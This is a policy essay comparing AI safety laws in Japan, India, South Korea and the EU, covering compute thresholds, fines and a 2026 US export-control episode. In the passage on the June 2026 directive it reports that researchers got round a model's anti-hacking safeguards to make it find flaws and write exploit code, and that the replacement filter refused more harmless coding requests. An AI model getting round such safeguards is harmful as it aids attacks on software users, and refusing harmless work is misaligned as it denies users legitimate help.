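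In February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit, India introduced a binding rule on AI-generated content. Online platforms must label it and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The rule doesn't cover dangerous abilities in AI models. At the summit, Sarvam and other Indian developers joined leading American laboratories in voluntary commitments to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The language testing could help safety, because safeguards trained mainly in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the Delhi commitments don't include a promise to hold back a model that proves too dangerous.

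### "Our models are too weak to be dangerous"

Supporters of light duties often treat three independent arguments as one. One is that only the most capable models are dangerous. On this view, a domestic model a year or two behind them adds little to what anyone can already download, and testing whether it can help someone make nerve agents wastes money.

Japan's industrial strategy fits this argument quite well. The second plan relies on robots and "vertical AI", which is AI built for a single field such as shipbuilding. A system that plans how to weld a hull would probably be of little use to a terrorist.

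The main objection is that the same developers say they are at the frontier. Mistral says in its white paper that it has built "a frontier AI company in Europe", and Mensch has compared its models to Anthropic's Mythos. A company can hardly use that claim to win customers and then ask regulators to treat its models as harmless. Public money also weakens the argument over time, because it is meant to make the models stronger.

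Supporters can reply that the exemption should depend on the model, not the company. If a Mistral model became dangerous, it would lose its exemption. This works only if somebody checks, so every new general-purpose model would need at least a cheap screening test. This approach would also bring the policy close to one in which duties rise with scale.

### "Fixed duties fall hardest on newcomers"

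A small company can accept that its model needs testing and still object that the same test takes a larger share of its revenue than of a large company's. Unclear rules add to this disadvantage because a large company can pay lawyers to interpret them.

The Japanese government set up a working group in October 2026 to review the AI law. As the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) ("Working group drafts safety duties and enforceable orders for high-performance AI"), one opinion in the group was that companies will hold back if they can't tell whether a rule covers them, and another was that rules Japan cannot enforce abroad would burden mainly domestic firms. A law aimed at large American companies could then put their Japanese competitors at a disadvantage.

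One objection, again, is that the state could pay for the test, since governments that want to build an industry already spend far more than the test would cost. One per cent of the 1 trillion yen that Japan plans to give its new AI company would pay for about thirty $2 million tests.

Supporters can answer that money doesn't make up for lost time. A start-up has to wait for evaluators to test its finished model, and it may have nothing else to sell in the meantime. That is a serious problem if the regulator is slow. But a government could give evaluators a deadline and let the company release the model if they miss it. Most models would still get a test, and the company would know its release date in advance. The cost argument is therefore quite strong against duplicate paperwork and vague rules, but weak against a publicly funded test with a deadline.

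### "Without an industry we will have no say"

The last argument is that a domestic industry gives a country influence, because if governments agree on safety rules later, those that host developers will write them. Mensch warns in the white paper that dependence on foreign technology leaves Europe with "a diminished voice on the global stage". Ha told Yoo that AI is "basically a projection of certain values", that these values come from the data, and that most global models are trained on American data. The Japanese plan refers to "negotiating power" and to making Japan indispensable to other countries.

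A 2026 dispute in Britain gives some support to the case for building the industry first. According to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. A government's testing expertise is of limited use if a foreign company can refuse to hand over the model.

However, a national champion wouldn't solve that problem. France can inspect Mistral as closely as its laws allow, but this gives it no right to inspect Anthropic's models. Access to a large market may give better leverage, and the EU has used it to impose duties on American developers without hosting a frontier developer. The government may also lose some influence over its own champion. After years of subsidising a company and sparing it from rules, ministers may find it awkward to fine it or block its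 main product.

Supporters have a good reply on market access. A country can credibly threaten to exclude a foreign model only if it can manage without that model. If a whole civil service runs on one American system, banning that system would hurt the government more than the company. Even a somewhat worse domestic alternative makes the threat more credible. The Japanese government is trying to keep the freedom to drop a model by designing GENAI so that it doesn't depend on any single one.

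This is a strong argument for funding an industry but a much weaker one for light safety duties, since a government can fund a developer and still require it to test its models. To justify light duties on these grounds, supporters need to show that stricter ones would stop the industry from growing.

### After the security alarms of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their own security flaws. OpenAI limited the release of a similar model a week later. Bhutia wrote in June, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, that governments which had hoped light regulation would bring innovation were changing their minds. White reports that by September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were supporting a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development.

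The Japanese government has changed its position considerably. It drafted its second AI plan with Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The final plan promised to review the AI law and to recruit more technical staff for Japan's AI Safety Institute. The working group began its review in October and noted that the state's powers under Article 16 apply only after somebody's rights have been harmed, so officials may be unable to demand a report about a danger that has not yet caused harm.

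The group's secretariat sorted AI into four categories by performance and type of risk. It saw a strong need for new binding law only where a high-performance model poses specified risks, such as cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three categories.

On 27 November the government outlined a bill along these lines, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

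| | Law of 2025 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Any business that develops or uses AI | Providers of AI above a performance level still to be set, including foreign ones |
| What they must do | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures against specified risks and report to the state |
| What the state can do | Study, advise and ask for cooperation | Recommend measures, then issue binding orders |
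| What happens on refusal | No penalty | Penalties for failing to report or to obey an order |

A company would be punished only for failing to report or for ignoring an order to improve its safeguards, not just for having poor ones, according to 日本時事新聞 in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) ("Penalties only for failing to report or obey orders; foreign providers covered"). Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term at one year. The maximum fine is less than a third of the cost of the $2 million test, so deterrence would depend mostly on the prospect of prison or bad publicity.

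However, the government hasn't abandoned its industry-first policy. Jiji Press thinks the duty to prevent cyberattacks is aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether it also covers Japanese companies depends on where the performance threshold is set, and a threshold of 10^26 operations, as in California, would probably exempt all of them for now. The working group heard from three Japanese companies, NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and three American ones. One member of the group warned that the computing power needed for a given ability will keep falling, so the law should also use a measure of what models can do.

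Japan is also loosening other rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* ("Japan plans sweeping legal reforms for the use of AI"), reports that the government will review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to make AI easier to use. A separate council aims to recommend reforms by about May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Japan can let a hospital, for example, use AI more freely while requiring the developer of the most powerful models to report to the state.

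India shows less sign of a change. It appears on neither published list of countries that signed the Paris Call in November 2026. That is weak evidence, because the Japanese prime minister didn't sign either, and her government outlined its penalties less than three weeks later.

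## The case for duties that rise with scale: South Korea and the European Union

Japan's draft bill would put safety duties only on providers whose AI passes a certain performance level. South Korea and the European Union already have binding laws of this kind. Both give light duties to most model developers and demanding ones to the few that train the largest models.

Defenders of this approach accept that a very capable model needs serious testing wherever it comes from, and that a start-up can't handle as much paperwork as a leading laboratory. They think these two concerns rarely conflict, because a model usually has to be large to be very dangerous, and a company that can afford to train a large model can afford to test it. A company can also work out before training whether its model will exceed a size threshold, but has to guess whether it will exceed an ability threshold until it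 has tested the finished model.

### How to measure scale

Both laws measure scale by training compute, which a developer can estimate from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, a computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It does about four more per parameter to work out how each one should change.

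Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. That is 60 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 6 per cent of South Korea's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would reach the EU's threshold at about 17 trillion tokens and South Korea's at about 167 trillion.

The two lines also imply very different budgets. Suppose an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its full speed and rents for $2 an hour. The last column compares the rent with the $2 million safety test from the earlier examples.

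| Model | Training compute | H100 hours | Rent | Test as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 6 × 10^24 | 4.2 million | $8.3 million | 24% |
| At the EU's line | 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 14% |
| At South Korea's line | 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 1.4% |

These figures cover only the final training run, so the test takes a smaller share of a developer's whole budget. Even so, a company at the Korean threshold could pay for the test fairly easily, while one at the EU threshold would notice the expense.

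For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) describes a Korean model with 102 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. If every parameter were active, training would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. But the model would need about 83 billion active parameters to reach that threshold, and Upstage's next model uses only 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters per token.

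### South Korea's three tracks

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes how the country first moved towards an EU-style law for the whole economy, while the United States mostly preferred rules for particular sectors. The Act is milder than the EU's law. It bans no uses of AI and has lower penalties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* points out. The Act has three tracks, and a company can be on more than one.

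The first track covers high-impact AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights in ten areas, including healthcare, hiring, loans, transport and nuclear power. Eichen, who analysed the decree and guidelines for an association of privacy professionals, explains that whether a system counts as high-impact often depends on human oversight. A bank's AI probably counts if it rejects loan applications by itself, but probably doesn't if a loan officer properly reviews each case and makes the decision.

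Companies on this track must manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep a human in charge and store records for five years. A company that uses someone else's system without materially changing it can rely on some of the developer's work. In January, the government said that no Korean service was yet on this track, though driverless cars could be one day (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*).

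The second track is transparency. A company that offers generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the AI produces. An invisible watermark is enough for a cartoon, but a realistic fake video needs a label that people can recognise. These duties don't depend on scale, so a five-person start-up with a chatbot has the same ones as OpenAI.

Only the third track, for high-performance AI, rises with scale. The news site Digital Today reports the ministry's three conditions:

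1. Training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. The model uses cutting-edge technology.
3. Its risks could broadly and significantly affect people's fundamental rights.

A model must meet all three conditions, so the second and third can only make the group smaller. An earlier draft may have covered more models. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, described that draft as covering systems above 10^26 operations "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk".

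The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of November 2025, cites the American standard and advances in the technology as reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. The ministry knew that the EU had set its threshold ten times lower, and wrote that it had "focused on promoting rather than regulating". The decree counts total operations over the whole of training, but the English translation, like several foreign accounts, mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A developer would need about a hundred billion H100s to reach that speed.

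### What a covered developer must do

Eichen sets out the duties of a Korean company whose new model meets all three conditions. Many of these duties come from non-binding guidelines that interpret the law.

- It looks for errors, security flaws and ways to misuse the model, partly through red-teaming, and updates its assessment every quarter.
- People outside the development, business and marketing teams judge how severe and how likely each risk is. After the company has reduced a risk, they repeat the assessment to check that the fix worked.
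- A dedicated team watches for incidents, such as physical harm or a loss of control over the model. It reports one to the ministry within 24 hours, sends a first account of its response within seven days and reports on the resolution within 15.
- The company sends the ministry documents on all of this within three months of finding that the model qualifies, and again within a month if a change makes the model riskier.

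A company would need specialists to do this work. But Eichen's account includes no duty to hold back a model whose risks the developer can't reduce, though the Seoul signatories had promised to do so. The law firm Cooley says the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

The ministry can't fine a developer for a poor risk assessment alone. It first has to order an improvement, and if the company disobeys, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The legal publisher Chambers lists two other grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI in advance and, for large foreign companies, failing to appoint a local representative. A company that ignored an order to run the $2 million test would risk a fine of about 1 per cent of the test's cost. It would probably worry far more about losing the right to run its service.

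### What the grace period suspends

Sources disagree about whether the grace period covers only fines or investigations too, mostly because the ministry changed its policy shortly before the law took effect. In October 2025 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament he was considering pausing investigations to ease the pressure on start-ups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*. In the November press release, officials still promised a pause only in fines and said they were collecting opinions on the details.

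On 21 January 2026, the day before the law took effect, the ministry announced that the pause would cover both for at least a year and that it would investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Digital Today reported this at the time. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), which links to the ministry's releases, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* give the same account. Jie's report that there would be no investigations at all leaves out the exception.

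It is less clear whether the pause covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim include them, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue them. The two accounts are compatible in practice, because the ministry keeps its legal power to issue orders but will rarely have an investigation to base one on.

The exception is a poor fit for the third track. Testing a very capable model is meant to find dangers before anyone dies, but until at least January 2027 the ministry will normally investigate only after serious harm. Officials have said they may extend the pause.

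### Public chips for national models

The ministry that enforces the Basic Act also runs a competition to build national foundation models. It lends the competing teams Nvidia's B200 chips, which are a little over twice as fast as H100s. In August 2026 it chose LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage for the final stage and dropped a fourth team, Motif Technologies. 박 (2026) reports that the ministry will pick two winners in early 2027 and also wants to develop a top-tier model (*업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, "Upstage, LG and SKT reach the final stage").

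The teams could earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* ("LG AI Research, SKT and Upstage are the final three"). Safety was not a separate category, though the experts may have considered it.

Much larger sums are available for the wider technology industry. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) mentions a new fund of 763 billion won ($503 million), about 25,000 times the maximum fine, for companies in AI, chips, displays and other technology. The ministry has also said it will seek a budget to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments, so it accepts in principle that the state can pay for some safety work.

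Ha Jung-woo, the former Naver executive who once urged parliament to put promotion first, now runs the presidential council on AI strategy day to day. He defends the spending as protection against losing access to foreign models. After the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026, Ha warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*). He also wants to review whether the competition is still viable and how the country can narrow the gap with the leaders.

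None of the four second-round models comes near the Korean threshold. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* ("Comparing the specifications of the final four"; 서, 2026) lists their sizes, which can be used with the formula to calculate how many training tokens each would need to reach the threshold.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
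|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 37 billion | 45 trillion | 450 trillion |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 51 trillion | 505 trillion |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 15 billion | 111 trillion | 1,111 trillion |
| Motif 3 Beta | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 13 billion | 128 trillion | 1,282 trillion |

If Upstage trained Solar Open 2 on 20 trillion tokens, the number used for the first Solar Open, training took 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold. The company transferred some of the weights from the first model, according to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), so one could argue that the earlier training also counts. Even adding the highest possible figure for that training would bring the total to only 14 per cent of the Korean threshold.

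A.X K2's training compute can also be estimated from the chips used. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a plan to train for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips, and SK Telecom chose the model's design to fit that budget. At full speed and ordinary 16-bit precision, those chips would do about 7 × 10^24 operations in 70 days. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers could double that figure, but real training runs are much slower than full speed. The total is therefore at most 14 per cent of the Korean line and probably below the EU's line too.

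K-EXAONE 2.0 could conceivably have crossed the EU's threshold, which would have required training on 45 trillion tokens, a large but not absurd amount. Crossing South Korea's threshold would have required 450 trillion, which is not plausible. So no model from the national programme is subject to the safety duties in South Korea's own law. All four teams have published their models' weights, so these releases are permanent.

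### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act also divides general-purpose models by scale, but its first tier starts much lower. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence is usually exempt from the first two duties. Solar Open 2 would almost certainly fall in this tier if Upstage offered it in Europe, since it would pass 10^23 operations after little more than 1 trillion training tokens.

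The second tier is for models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

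A developer in this tier must also red-team and otherwise test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these general duties.

A signatory first writes a framework that sets its own limits on risk. For each model, it must then examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It works out how each could happen, tests the model, adds safeguards and compares the remaining risk with its limits. If that risk is acceptable, the signatory sends the AI Office a report justifying the release. After release, it has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Small companies may write simpler reports,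 but they must still examine all four dangers.

Unlike South Korea's threshold, the EU's probably applies to a leading domestic company. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That would be twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of South Korea's.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

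Under that formula, penalties rise with scale less consistently than the safety duties do, which is hard on small developers. For a company with a turnover of €40 million, 3 per cent is €1.2 million, but the maximum fine is still €15 million, more than a third of its turnover. For most other breaches of the Act, small companies face the lower of the two figures, but the article on general-purpose models has no such rule. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

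The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026, mostly changed other parts of the Act. It kept the 10^25 line and the duties above it, which apply to a handful of model developers, but eased the rules on using AI, which affect thousands of ordinary businesses. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. It also extended some of the relief for small firms to companies outgrowing that category, with up to about 750 employees.

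| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Line for safety duties | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| A model above the line | Has duties only if it meets two further conditions | Has duties unless the developer shows it is an exception |
| A dangerous model below the line | Has no such duties unless the government changes the rules | Has duties if the Commission designates it |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
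| Enforcement | Mostly paused until at least January 2027 | Since August 2026 |

### Capable models that needed little compute

Compute is only a proxy for danger. It measures how much calculation went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would take only 6 × 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. The company in the worked example could then build it without coming near the Korean threshold.

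The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, notes that small teams have already built influential models cheaply. DeepSeek is the best-known case. Its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. R1's base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and about 3 per cent of South Korea's.

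South Korea may have an example of its own. 안 reports that when the ministry dropped Motif from the competition, an official said its model had come close to those of the world's leading technology companies on difficult agent and coding benchmarks. Coding ability is closely related to the ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Motif's model has fewer active parameters than any of its rivals' models. However, officials tend to be kind to losing teams, and a benchmark score doesn't measure danger.

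A fixed compute threshold can also cover the wrong models. A newcomer may waste a lot of compute on a mediocre model and then face duties meant for the leaders. As chips become cheaper, more companies will pass 10^25 operations with models that are no longer remarkable. EU rules partly address this by letting developers contest the presumption and the Commission change the threshold.

Some critics object to the duties themselves. In *통합적 접근의 명암* ("The light and shade of an integrated approach"), a report for the American think tank ITIF, 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue that compute thresholds and similar reporting rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Lee makes a related point, that the Korean law regulates a company's processes but includes little about whether the resulting system is safe. This is a fair criticism of a law that a developer can satisfy by filing complete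 documents about a dangerous model. It applies less to the EU code, which makes a release depend on the remaining risk.

Defenders can accept most of this and still want a compute threshold as a first filter, to pick out the few models a regulator should examine closely, with other measures to correct its mistakes. The California experts likewise favoured combining compute with other measures. Which models a law covers then depends on how it combines them. In the EU, a model can enter the upper tier through its compute *or* through its abilities and reach, whereas in South Korea it must meet the compute threshold *and* the other conditions. A dangerous model below the compute threshold is therefore not covered in South Korea, however badly it does on a safety test.

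### Proportionality or exemption?

A light duty is proportionate if the model is less dangerous, but it is closer to an exemption if the government hasn't checked. In January 2026 the South Korean government believed that no existing model met the conditions for the third track, according to Jie. Yet Epoch AI had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations. Either the government didn't accept such estimates or it thought that even this model failed one of the other conditions. Either way, it seems to have expected the track to be empty at first.

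When the draft decree came out, Korean civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry complained that it would hurt competitiveness (Lee, 2025, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation*). An opinion piece for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, accused the ministry of neutralising the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach.

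In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, 98 per cent said they were not ready to comply with the law. Hardly any of them could have been thinking of the high-performance track, since reaching it would take a training run costing more than $100 million. Their worries must mostly concern labels and high-impact uses, where the duties don't rise with the size of the company. So the law requires quite a lot of a start-up that uses AI to screen job applicants, but doesn't require LG to safety-test a 750-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

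The government's defenders can reasonably reply that the threshold applies equally to Korean and American models. Korean developers could also reach it, since about 18,000 B200s could do 10^26 operations in 70 days, and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. If the national programme succeeds, the procedures for the third track will be ready when its winners enter it. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that parliament passed the law "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," not because it was perfect.

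This reply answers the charge of favouritism well, but it is much weaker on danger because it assumes that a Korean model will become dangerous only after it crosses the threshold. DeepSeek's example suggests that a good team can get close to the leaders with far less compute. The Korean threshold is therefore closer to an exemption at present, while the EU's is closer to proportionality because it covers at least one European company and lets the Commission add models below it.

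Korean politicians have begun to discuss the gap. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments to the Basic Act in about six weeks in the summer of 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, "About ten bills to amend the AI Basic Act"). One of them would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. If the danger alone were enough for designation, this would give South Korea something like the Commission's power over models below the line. In November the council that Ha helps to run decided that the government should amend existing laws, including the Basic Act, before it writes new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, "Amending existing laws comes first"). Such an amendment would therefore at least be consistent with the government's plans.

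The ministry could also act without a new law. It supplies the chips for the national models, so it could require each of the three remaining teams to pass a test for dangerous abilities before publishing its next weights. At $2 million per team, the tests would cost $6 million, a little over 1 per cent of the new technology fund.

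## The case for securing access and governing use

Even if the South Korean ministry tested every national model, many Koreans would still use American models that the ministry can't inspect before release. Some researchers conclude that a middle power gains little safety by regulating the companies that build models. They think it should instead govern how people use AI, prepare for misuse and keep its access to the strongest foreign systems.

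Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, makes this case to AI safety advocates in his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He thinks they have treated middle powers mainly as a way to change what laboratories do in the United States and China.

### Rules that foreign laboratories can escape

Formally, the EU only sets conditions for selling in its market. But few companies would build a separate model for Europe, so the conditions affect how a developer trains the one model it sells everywhere. Leicht expects American laboratories to accept this only while compliance is a small burden. Once a rule becomes too burdensome, they can ask the US government to intervene and use their economic leverage. If the AI Office told OpenAI to hold back a model for three months, for example, Washington could threaten tariffs, and European businesses that relied on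 OpenAI would press the Commission to give way.

Leicht nevertheless praises the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which he calls "a very effective implementation tool" for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. He doubts that the Commission could enforce those rules against a developer with American backing, and he is unsure how much the rules' transparency requirements add to California's Senate Bill 53. His doubt about enforcement was a prediction, because he was writing seven months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

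He also thinks this kind of rule works best the first time a government tries it. The EU's data protection law changed foreign companies' behavior partly because officials built the compliance system before it met much political resistance. AI now gets attention from presidents and prime ministers, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies.

In Leicht's view, the attempts also make safety advocates less credible. American politicians come to dismiss their proposals as ideas imported from Europe. At home, ministers want to use their limited influence in Washington for national aims, and they distrust advisers who would use it on a global problem. Leicht complains that advocates have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the AI race. As a result, governments listen to them less on matters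 where their expertise would help, such as preparing for misuse.

Much of the harm will reach middle powers anyway. Leicht expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. He also thinks these governments will have fewer remedies if AI replaces many workers. The US government can tax AI companies to support people who lose their jobs, but other governments can't easily tax profits made in California.

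The earlier numbers show why a national government might agree with him. Suppose ten equally dangerous models are on sale, nine of them foreign. Each has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a $1 billion attack, and the home country bears a tenth of any damage, so its expected loss is $10 million. The government can spend $2 million on testing the domestic model, which again prevents four-fifths of the harm from that model, or spend the same sum on better security for the country's banks and hospitals, which we assume would halve the damage at home from all ten.

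| Use of the $2 million | Harm prevented at home | Harm prevented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Test the domestic model | $0.8 million | $7.2 million |
| Improve defences at home | $5 million | None |

A government that counts only harm to its own residents will choose the defences, although the test prevents more harm in total. Leicht hopes that defensive technology will also benefit other countries, which would narrow the difference.

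### What carries over to domestic developers

Leicht's claim that laboratories can escape burdensome rules applies only to foreign laboratories. Mistral has no superpower backing it, so the French government can inspect it without worrying about Washington's reaction, though Mistral can still lobby ministers or threaten to move abroad.

His claim about credibility partly applies here. Imposing a safety duty on Mistral would not use up any of France's influence over the United States. But ministers may resent advice to burden a national company when most of the benefit goes to foreigners, as it does in the table.

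The claim about harm applies fully to France, because testing French models doesn't protect anyone there from dangerous foreign ones. This is a reason to build defences whatever the rules for developers are, but it doesn't justify leaving Mistral's models untested.

A government that took this approach would probably put most duties on organisations that deploy AI, such as banks and hospitals. Mistral would have to satisfy those customers, but its promises about training and testing could stay voluntary.

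### The American directive of June 2026

A country that leaves frontier training to foreign companies depends on those companies and their governments for access to frontier models. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could interrupt that access.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

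On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model to any foreign person anywhere. It needed one to serve a ministry in Seoul or to let a French engineer in its own San Francisco office use the models.

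The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable and Mythos. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. They "went dark worldwide" for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result,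 but if it is correct, the order cut allies off from a useful product without denying attackers the ability that had alarmed officials.

The US government's reasons for the controls are still not entirely clear. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the letter was not public and cites a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Jacob Helberg, a US official, defended the controls as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

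The order's legal basis was new. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department didn't already have this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

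The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Mythos returned first for American organisations, while Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to foreign partners.

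The episode could have been an aberration, but similar ones followed:

- In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports.
- In July, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that it approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).
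- In September, the White House ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with the UK's AI Security Institute. It reversed this in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

The September order explains why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. It also weakens the case for relying on access, since even a close ally with an unusually capable testing institute was denied it. Yet the US government reversed both the June and the September orders within weeks, which suggests that allies should expect interruptions more than permanent exclusion. The Commerce Department still has the power to withdraw access again, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

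### Upstage's "big shrimp"

Four days after the order, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told reporters in Seoul that any country could cut off access to its AI if it chose, so South Korea should develop its own technology as far as it could. He said the country should become a "big shrimp", a play on a Korean proverb about a shrimp caught in a fight between whales. He wanted more than ten times the current state support. He also said that countries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were approaching Upstage because they saw South Korea as neutral (DigitalToday, 2026).

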